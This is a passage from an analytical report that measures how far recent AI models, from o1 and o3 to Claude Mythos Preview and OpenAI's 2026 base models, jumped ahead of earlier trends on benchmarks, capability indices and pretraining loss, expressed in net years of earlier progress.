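Each extra year between the assumed date of a zero score and GPT-4o's release adds 5.2 years to the result. The jump exceeds ten net years only if progress from zero began more than two years before GPT-4o, and the published scores don't show when it began. Testing older models now would help, but Epoch AI could not get results for the original GPT-4 on its mock AIME, and the earliest version of GPT-4 it could use dates from April 2024.

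GPT-4o's earlier score is also doubtful. OpenAI's announcement gives it as 12% in the text, but the appendix lists single-attempt scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for o1. Using the appendix scores raises the jump to 27.7 net years, still assuming a score of zero in 2020.

More importantly, GPT-4o did not hold the record. Yang and colleagues list a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised for mathematics, from May 2024, that solved 7 of that year's 30 AIME problems, or 23%. Using that record brings the result for o1 below ten, to 8.4 net years early, even if we keep the assumption of zero in 2020.

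The same table has a second set of scores, for systems that make many attempts and use a scoring model to choose among them. The specialised Gemini solved 8 problems this way in May, and Alibaba's Qwen2-Math solved 11 in August. OpenAI did something similar with o1, choosing from 1,000 attempts, and got 93%. On this metric, o1 was 6.4 net years early if the trend starts from zero in 2020, but only 1.3 if it starts from the May score. The second trend uses only measured scores, but its rate is based on a gain of three problems in three months.

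*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports scores for several Google models on the 2025 exam, which provide another check on the assumption. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 29.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, 88.0%. Compared with the trend in Google's earlier scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was between 1.7 and 3.3 net years early, depending on whether Gemini 1.5 Pro is dated by its May 2024 version or its September update. Flash models are Google's cheaper ones, so the company's best earlier score may have been higher and the jump smaller. The comparison shows how much smaller a jump can look once the earlier rate has been measured, though it doesn't tell us how early o1 was.

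MATH and the AIME give different estimates for o1 mainly because scores on the two tests were at different stages when it was released. Scores tend to rise slowly while nearly every question is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. By 2024, the earlier rate of progress on MATH included the fast middle stage, while the rate on the AIME covered only the slow beginning. A steady improvement in mathematics could therefore look like half a year of earlier progress on MATH and several years on the AIME.

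OpenAI's own charts are smoother and show o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of computing power. The public saw only two or three points on those curves.

### ARC-AGI and its two histories

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Every puzzle has a different rule, but none needs more than basic ideas such as objects and counting, which children have by about age four. Two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

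Language models did badly for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, then 75.7% for o3:

earlier rate = (5 − 0) / 4 = 1.25 points a year

gross years = (75.7 − 5) / 1.25 = 56.6

net years = 56.6 − 0.6 = 56

But language models were never the best systems on this test. ARC-AGI had its own prize competitions, whose entrants wrote special software for the puzzles. According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, the record in those contests was 20% in 2020, 33% in 2023 and 55.5% in 2024. On that series:

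earlier rate = (55.5 − 20) / 4.5 = 7.9 points a year

gross years = (75.7 − 55.5) / 7.9 = 2.6

net years = 2.6 − 0.1 = 2.5

The logit scale also gives 2.5 net years. The model's score is therefore either 56 or 2.5 years early, depending on which models count as predecessors.

**Test sets.** These calculations mix scores from different sets of puzzles. GPT-3's zero was on the public set, while GPT-4o's 5% and o3's 75.7% were on a semi-private set of 100. On the public set, GPT-4o solved 9% and o3 solved 82.8%, so using that set throughout makes o3 32 net years early instead of 56. The prize record is from a third, fully private set.

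Other language models had already beaten GPT-4o before o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports semi-private set scores of 14% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18% for o1-preview. If o1-preview is counted as the last record before o3, o3's jump falls to 13.6 net years. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, 15 days before o3's result. ARC Prize later wrote that ordinary chain-of-thought systems cluster around a ceiling of 30%. If o1 scored 30%, o3 was about seven net years early.

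The table compares the main versions.

| Earlier scores | o3's score | Net years |
|---|---|---|
| Language models: GPT-3 0% (May 2020) to GPT-4o 5% (May 2024) | 75.7% | 56 |
| The same models on the public puzzles: 0% to 9% | 82.8% | 32 |
| Language models: GPT-3 0% to o1-preview 18% (September 2024) | 75.7% | 13.6 |
| Language models: GPT-4o 5% to o1-preview 18% | 75.7% | 1.2 |
| Prize contests: 20% (2020) to 55.5% (November 2024) | 75.7% | 2.5 |
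| Public leaderboard: 43% (June 2024) to 53.6% (December 2024) | 75.7% | 1.0 |

The fourth row is defensible because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview set two fast records in a row, which is enough for AI Impacts to accept a faster trend. The last row uses o3's own test set and a leaderboard that allows commercial models and internet access. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the 53.6%, two days before o3's result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 14%, but the software developer Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% by having it write up to 500 programs per puzzle, testing them on the examples and improving the best ones.

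**Training on the puzzles.** OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Prize entrants commonly train on these puzzles too, and one leading 2024 team also used 400,000 artificial ones. The training is a bigger problem when comparing o3 with GPT-3 and GPT-4o, which nobody had prepared for the test this way. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training for comparison.

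ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, both below the prize record of 55.5%. In a series of language models that leaves out the December version, those scores are 5.0 and 7.8 net years early, compared with 13.6 for the December version. OpenAI had not trained the April version directly on ARC-AGI, but it had also given it less computing power and tuned it for chat, so the lack of ARC-AGI training does not explain the whole drop.

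o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $26 a puzzle, by ARC Prize's revised estimate. A second run with 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5% and cost about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. Using the 87.5% score would raise the result on the prize series from 2.5 net years to 4.0, but most of that increase comes from the extra spending. Prize entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so o3 could not have entered, and a series of records set within the contest's budget would show no jump from o3.

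AI Impacts asks how early anyone reached a score, so the prize and public leaderboard series are the fairer comparison. They give between one and two and a half years of earlier progress. ARC Prize also noted that a large combination of low-compute prize entries could solve 81% of the private puzzles, so the methods that came before o3 could together solve more puzzles than any single entry did.

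The language model series instead shows how suddenly general-purpose models learned to solve such puzzles without special software. The jump was large, and ARC Prize called it a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". But 56 years is a poor measure of it, because the earlier rate depends on GPT-4o solving 5 puzzles out of 100. If it had solved 10, the figure would be 26 years. By AI Impacts' standard, a jump from such a trend would not be robust.

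### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Tests with floors and ceilings exaggerate some gains and hide others. One remedy is to combine several tests of different difficulty into a single scale. In April 2026, Epoch AI used such scales to examine whether AI progress had sped up.

It tracked four metrics:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's time horizon.
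- A mathematics index that combines MATH's hardest problems, FrontierMath, the mock AIME and results from a site called MathArena.
- An index from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code and have five attempts to submit a working program.

For the mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and steepness a for each question, from the formula

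chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A question that every model fails or every model solves provides little information about the differences between them. The formula measures those differences using other questions, so the scale can continue past the point where a single test stops being useful.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each metric, from slowest to fastest growth. In the table, t is the time in years and the other letters are fitted parameters.

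| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) |

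Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data and measured how well it predicted later releases, to avoid rewarding curves that only describe the past. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test. Its main score was the average error over the next six months. It also removed single releases or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would have scored best.

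The result could also depend on which models go into the series, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first used only models that set a record, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score to date for every day. The fourth drew straight lines between records, which keeps frequent small releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

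Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. The resulting fit had a one-off jump in level when reasoning models arrived, followed by a slope two to three times as steep as for other models.

The jump in level is small when converted into years. On Epoch AI's general index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 130, and o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview, scored 136.6. If the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the previous record, o1-mini was 0.6 net years early at the 8 points a year that Epoch AI measured before April 2024, or 0.9 net years early at the 6 points a year it gives for non-reasoning models. Including Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini's score widens the range to 0.1–1.1 net years. The faster rise since then matters more, because the index has gained 14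 points a year since the first reasoning models.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's strict limits, with few attempts and no outside tools, are unlike the conditions developers train for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The three metrics on which progress sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check.

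The cause and the exact shape are also uncertain. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual metrics, so the study can't give a precise growth rate. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the time they introduced reasoning models, and the split can't separate these changes. A different analysis by Epoch AI puts the change in its general index in April 2024, five months before o1, and the change in time horizons in October. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed.

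### Where the tests stand at the end of 2026

The AIME no longer separates the best models. *AgentMath* (2025) lists o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at 98.7% on the 2024 exams and 99.5% on the 2025 exams when it could use tools. The 2024 exams had 30 problems, so its score was less than half a problem short of perfect. The best score had risen from below 25% to nearly 100% in about a year.

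Olympiad problems stayed difficult for models a little longer. On a set of short-answer problems, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports 61.1% for o3 and 80.0% for the version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that won olympiad gold that year. In 2026 the most advanced models moved on to open research problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

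ARC-AGI has had two harder successors. ARC-AGI-2, from early 2025, keeps the grids but uses more complex rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The best scores for ordinary model releases come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Early result | Best result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
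| ARC-AGI-1 | 0%, GPT-3 (2020) | 98.5%, several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 3%, released o3 (April 2025) | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, all leading models (March 2026) | 100%, GPT-6.2 |

The early ARC-AGI-3 figure is from The Decoder. The 100% score depends on software that lets the model keep its reasoning between moves. Faisal reports a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra with ARC Prize's standard software. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with that software, 81.2%.

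A score can jump as far as o3's did and still be only months ahead if the test is new enough. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% six weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That 70-point gain is almost the same as o3's over GPT-4o, but it equals only 0.7 net years because the record had risen from about 1% to 30% in the four months before. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which makes it 0.3 net years early.

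o3's 2024 gain did not immediately carry over to harder puzzles, as the released version's score on ARC-AGI-2 shows. Someone following only that test would have seen no jump when o3 came out. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models still depend on how well their training covers a subject, and that this causes new kinds of contamination even when the test puzzles are secret.

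Higher spending accounts for only part of the gains since then. The winner of the 2026 prize, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a system that runs offline, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Its agents run on an open language model and write and test programs, much as Berman's system did in 2024. Language models and prize software had separate records in 2024, but by 2026 the best prize entries included language models.

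On the original ARC-AGI, the slow language model trend would have reached o3's 75.7% in about 2080, 56 years after o3 did. That gap was never a realistic forecast of how long other developers would need. In the second half of 2026 alone, ARC Prize listed models from eleven developers above 75.7%, including an Alibaba model with only 27 billion parameters.

The prize trend was more accurate but still too slow. At 7.9 points a year, it would have reached 75.7% in mid-2027 and 98.5% in the spring of 2030. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% in June 2026, nearly four years ahead of that trend, though on the semi-private puzzles rather than the contest's private ones. If o3 had been a one-off jump, the lead would have stayed at about two and a half years.

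## The releases of 2026 on capability indices and pretraining loss

By late 2026, the best models had nearly perfect scores on many of the tests that had shown earlier jumps, including the AIME and the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Capability indices and pretraining loss could still measure further progress. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before its developers teach it to reason or to follow instructions. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell about as much in the nine months after February 2026 as it would have in five years at the earlier rate, but Epoch AI's index shows no change of pace at that time.

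### How an index joins many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula as Epoch AI's mathematics index, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's steepness, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%, and the steepness (a) sets how fast scores rise around that level. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the scores at once. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, but some must have been tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones to put those benchmarks on a common scale.

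Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and both have a steepness of 1. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A newer model with a capability of 4 should score 98% and 50%. The newer model gains 10 points on one test and 38 on the other, but both gains reflect the same two-unit increase in capability. Someone who had only the easy test would see a small gain because the older model was already near the maximum score.

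Rearranging the formula for a single benchmark gives

gain in capability = (logit of new score − logit of old score) / a

The steepness cancels when we divide the gain by the earlier rate, so an index built from one benchmark would give the same number of years as the logit scale.

An index has no built-in upper limit, but it needs a steady supply of harder tests. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, suggests that this could bias index scores towards straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to new models and developers train models in response to new benchmarks. The index's formula also determines which gains count as equal, so Lewis's objection that capability has no natural scale still applies.

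Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and also uses Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so a score of 153 on Anthropic's index does not mean the same as 153 on Epoch AI's, and subtracting a score on one index from a score on the other does not measure a gain. To express a jump on Anthropic's index in years of earlier progress, it has to be divided by the earlier yearly rate on that same index.

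### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to it because of its ability to attack software. Its scores on Anthropic's index had followed a nearly straight line until then. Anthropic fitted two connected lines to them and tried two dates for the break between the lines, as the article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes. If r is the new slope divided by the old one, and T is the time since the break, then

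gross years = r × T

net years = (r − 1) × T

The table applies these formulas to Anthropic's slopes, with the results in months.

| Start of the faster slope | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio | Months to Mythos Preview | Gross months | Net months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

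The two fits give speed-ups of 4.28 and 1.86 times, and the larger ratio comes mainly from the shorter period of its fit. Both fits describe the same final model, and their gross progress is almost equal. Net years depend less on the date of the break than the ratio does, though the two estimates of net years still differ by nearly three months.

The jump between the scores themselves is smaller than the second fit implies. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's graph. At 15.7 points a year, those eight points equal 6.1 gross months, or 4.1 net months. A slope of 67.4 points a year would have added 11 points in the same two months. The article acknowledges that its reading of the graph may be off, and a fitted line need not pass through Opus 4.6's score.

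Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which returned to the old trend. This time Anthropic estimated the slope through Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, or less than a month early, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or 5.1 months early.

All these estimates put Mythos Preview roughly four to seven months early. That was a large jump for a field where records often last only weeks, but it was only about a twentieth of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. A ten-year jump would have required a score about 160 points above Opus 4.6's.

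Opus 4.7 returned to the trend, but this does not cancel the jump, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and so doesn't enter a record series. Its return suggests that whatever improved Mythos Preview had not yet improved Anthropic's other models. One possible reason is size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that leaked information described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier of models larger than the Opus family. If Anthropic made a one-time increase in computing power, the lead should shrink as later models return to the usual growth. However, one outside estimate of the computing power used for Mythos Preview was close to the industry's long-term trend.

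Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from earlier AI models, but withheld the details. It also informally polled its technical staff and received 130 responses. On average, respondents estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic warned against treating this estimate as reliable. It thought a fourfold productivity gain would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

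*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also converts the 8.6 months into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 87. The conversion assumes that both metrics jump together. METR could not have checked the result, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

### Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity

Anthropic's strongest claims for Mythos Preview concerned cybersecurity, so a general index could understate the jump there. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. It puts Mythos Preview a net seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a net three months ahead, approximately, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

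Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the disagreement. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Scores on several of the first tests were also near the maximum. The difference became clear on newer tests such as ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software weakness into a working attack.

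ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 weaknesses allow the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Any choice of 50% or more would have given much the same result.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model attacks known weaknesses. Evidence on how well models find new ones is harder to convert into years. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious weaknesses made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of free use to look for such weaknesses, so the rise may partly reflect spending. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in curl, a data transfer tool whose code had already been heavily checked, including by earlier AI tools.

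Anthropic's next model in the family, Mythos 5, came out in June and was modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. This looks more like a one-time jump followed by ordinary progress than a continuing period of faster progress, though two months is a short time to judge.

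### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

Results from later models, including some that Anthropic had not released, were needed to tell whether the general trend had changed slope. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

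The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The net years, calculated from METR's ratios, show how far ahead of its old trend Anthropic would be after one year at the new pace.

| METR's estimate | New pace divided by old pace | Net years gained in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
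| The same, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| The same, across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Bot Mutiny summarises the main estimate as roughly two years of past progress in the last year. This gross figure is the total across several releases, not one model's jump. The net figure is a little under one year.

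Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. News reports left out some of this detail. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, although METR had compared the pace with an average over the previous year and a half.

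METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. These conclusions bear on whether the faster pace will last, but they don't change how many years of earlier progress the releases represent.

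A one-time jump in capability looks similar to a lasting change in the rate of progress when only a few data points follow it. Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading of the public data but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding the internal models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

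The internal models are useful evidence, but they can make a trend line too steep. If a graph dates old models by their release and unreleased models by an internal test, the newest scores appear early relative to the rest. At Anthropic's faster rate of about 29 points a year, a two-month difference in dating amounts to almost five points, which is as large as most estimates of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend.

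dprkay redrew METR's graph with different groups of models. A jump at Mythos Preview combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Assuming that the new slope began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview raised the ratio to 1.69. On either version, part of Anthropic's lead came from the jump, and each further year at the new slope would add 0.6 or 0.7 net years instead of 0.9.

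The speed-up remains when the Mythos models are left out. The remaining line, made up mostly of Opus models, rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. It would soon cross the Mythos line if both rates continued. dprkay suggests that the Opus models were catching up because Anthropic could use Mythos models to train them. If so, the rate of 34.8 points a year is temporary and a poor baseline for judging the next release.

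METR's ratio for all developers, 1.4, is the most relevant one for a record series. METR gives two possible reasons why it is lower than Anthropic's ratio of 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another explanation for Anthropic's change of pace. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The pace doubled once at each company, not twice across the field. The later doubling could therefore be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI.

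The catch-up explanation is a serious alternative to the view that AI assistance caused most of the speed-up, because the earlier doubling happened when AI agents could do little research. Anthropic's pace should level off at the new rate if it was catching up, but keep rising if AI was speeding up its own development. METR saw confidential evidence about the cause, but outsiders have only a few noisy data points from after the change.

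### OpenAI's loss for thirteen base models

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining but had no later training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures for its base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress and use it to agree on safety standards.

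OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same private sample of its own code. This loss is the same kind used in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 comparisons, but it is measured on code and per token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report METR's fit of two connected lines to 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. For the nine months from February to November 2026,

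fall in loss = 0.156 × 0.75 = 0.117

gross years = 0.117 / 0.022 = 5.3

net years = 5.3 − 0.75 = 4.6

The choice of scale makes little difference because the changes in loss are small. On raw perplexity, the same nine months are worth about 4.8 gross years. The fitting method has a larger effect. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from about four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). That is 3 to 7.5 gross years, or 2.3 to 6.8 net years.

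Even the lowest of these figures is far larger than Mythos Preview's lead, but it covers every OpenAI model since February, so it describes a change in slope rather than one release's jump. Nobody can build a record series for the whole field without the other developers' losses on the same code.

The figure is large mainly because loss had been falling very slowly, by 0.022 a year, which lowers perplexity by about 2% a year. The new rate lowers perplexity by 14% a year, close to the 12% a year by which the Penn Treebank record fell from 2014 to 2018. The comparison is rough, since one series covers code and the other newspaper articles, but the new rate is not obviously extraordinary.

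### Whether the old rate was normal

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the company's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from later stages of training.

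GPT-4.5 matters because METR fits its line to all the models, whereas AI Impacts would use only those that set records. If GPT-4.5 held the record until 2026, the weaker base models released after it would be excluded. The earlier rate would then be the faster rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, and later models would have to improve on GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5.2. Both changes would reduce the number of years of earlier progress that the later models represent.

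In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that delayed gains explain most of the break. OpenAI had struggled to train larger base models for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use.

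METR's own fit is consistent with a delay of that length. The fitted loss falls by about 0.19 or 0.20 from GPT-3.5 to November 2026, depending on when in 2022 the line starts, or roughly 0.045 a year on average. If that was OpenAI's normal pace, its base models were nearly two years behind it in February 2026 and had caught up by November. Under AI Impacts' method, such a late return to trend does not count as a jump.

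This calculation can't prove that the gains were delayed. It uses the 2026 results to decide what the normal pace was, so a line drawn this way will always show the newest models back on trend. The next few base models will be better evidence. If OpenAI was only catching up, the loss of its new models should soon fall more slowly. The unreleased internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so loss was still falling, but that is consistent with both explanations.

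Anthropic's figures give some support to the delay explanation. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, leaving Anthropic with less catching up to do. The two companies used different data, so the slopes of their loss curves are not directly comparable.

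Measurement could also account for part of the break. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 3% fewer tokens, a loss of 1.0 per token rises to about 1.03 even when the model predicts the code equally well. That increase would offset about 1.4 years of progress at the old rate and make the earlier trend look flatter than it was. The tokenizer change could not explain a fall that began in 2026, long after GPT-4o's release.

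The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of private code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. A second sample of text would be a useful check. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

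### GPT-4o and o3, equal on one metric and years apart on the other

Capability scores and pretraining loss had disagreed in the opposite direction for earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 eleven months apart. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. The table converts the gap into years of earlier progress, using Epoch AI's two rates for its index and METR's early rate for loss.

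| Metric | Gain from GPT-4o to o3 | Rate per year | Gross years | Net years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | About 0 | 0.022 | 0 | −0.9 |
| ECI, at the rate before April 2024 | 22 points | 8 points | 2.75 | 1.8 |
| ECI, at the later rate | 22 points | 15 points | 1.5 | 0.5 |

OpenAI made no progress on pretraining loss and fell eleven months behind its trend, but it made between one and a half and almost three years of progress on the capability index. The higher figure is closer to AI Impacts' method, because the lower one uses the later rate, which includes o3 itself. Neither figure measures o3's jump over the previous record, since o1 and other models came out between the two models being compared.

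Kaplan explains the gap by noting that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins, so it does not reflect anything the model learns afterwards. Techkoll reports from the same post that at Anthropic, too, large-scale reinforcement learning raised index scores considerably and left loss almost unchanged.

Pretraining loss broke its trend in 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index sped up at the corresponding time. This is harder to explain, because better prediction of text should help a model with most tasks. A METR note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, which Techkoll summarises, offers the possible explanation that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and both indices let them use many.

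Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and can always recognise a correct answer. If it can make ten independent attempts, it will succeed 89% of the time. Teaching a model to try again and check its work can therefore raise its benchmark scores a great deal without making it any better at predicting the next token.

The METR researchers hypothesize that the balance between these two sources of progress has changed at OpenAI. Before 2026, better use of output tokens could have raised the index while pretraining loss stayed flat. But for the index to keep rising at the same pace afterwards, those gains would have to slow just as pretraining improved, or the benefits of pretraining would have to arrive late. The hypothesis appears in a note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. One test would be to give old and new models the same benchmarks with a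 small, fixed number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow loss more closely than the ordinary index does.

The disagreement matters for Pachocki's proposal that companies not go below an agreed loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A company held at GPT-4o's loss could still have built o3, which was up to 2.75 gross years ahead on Epoch AI's index. Lorica also notes Anthropic's warning that such a limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

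## Counting how many metrics show a jump

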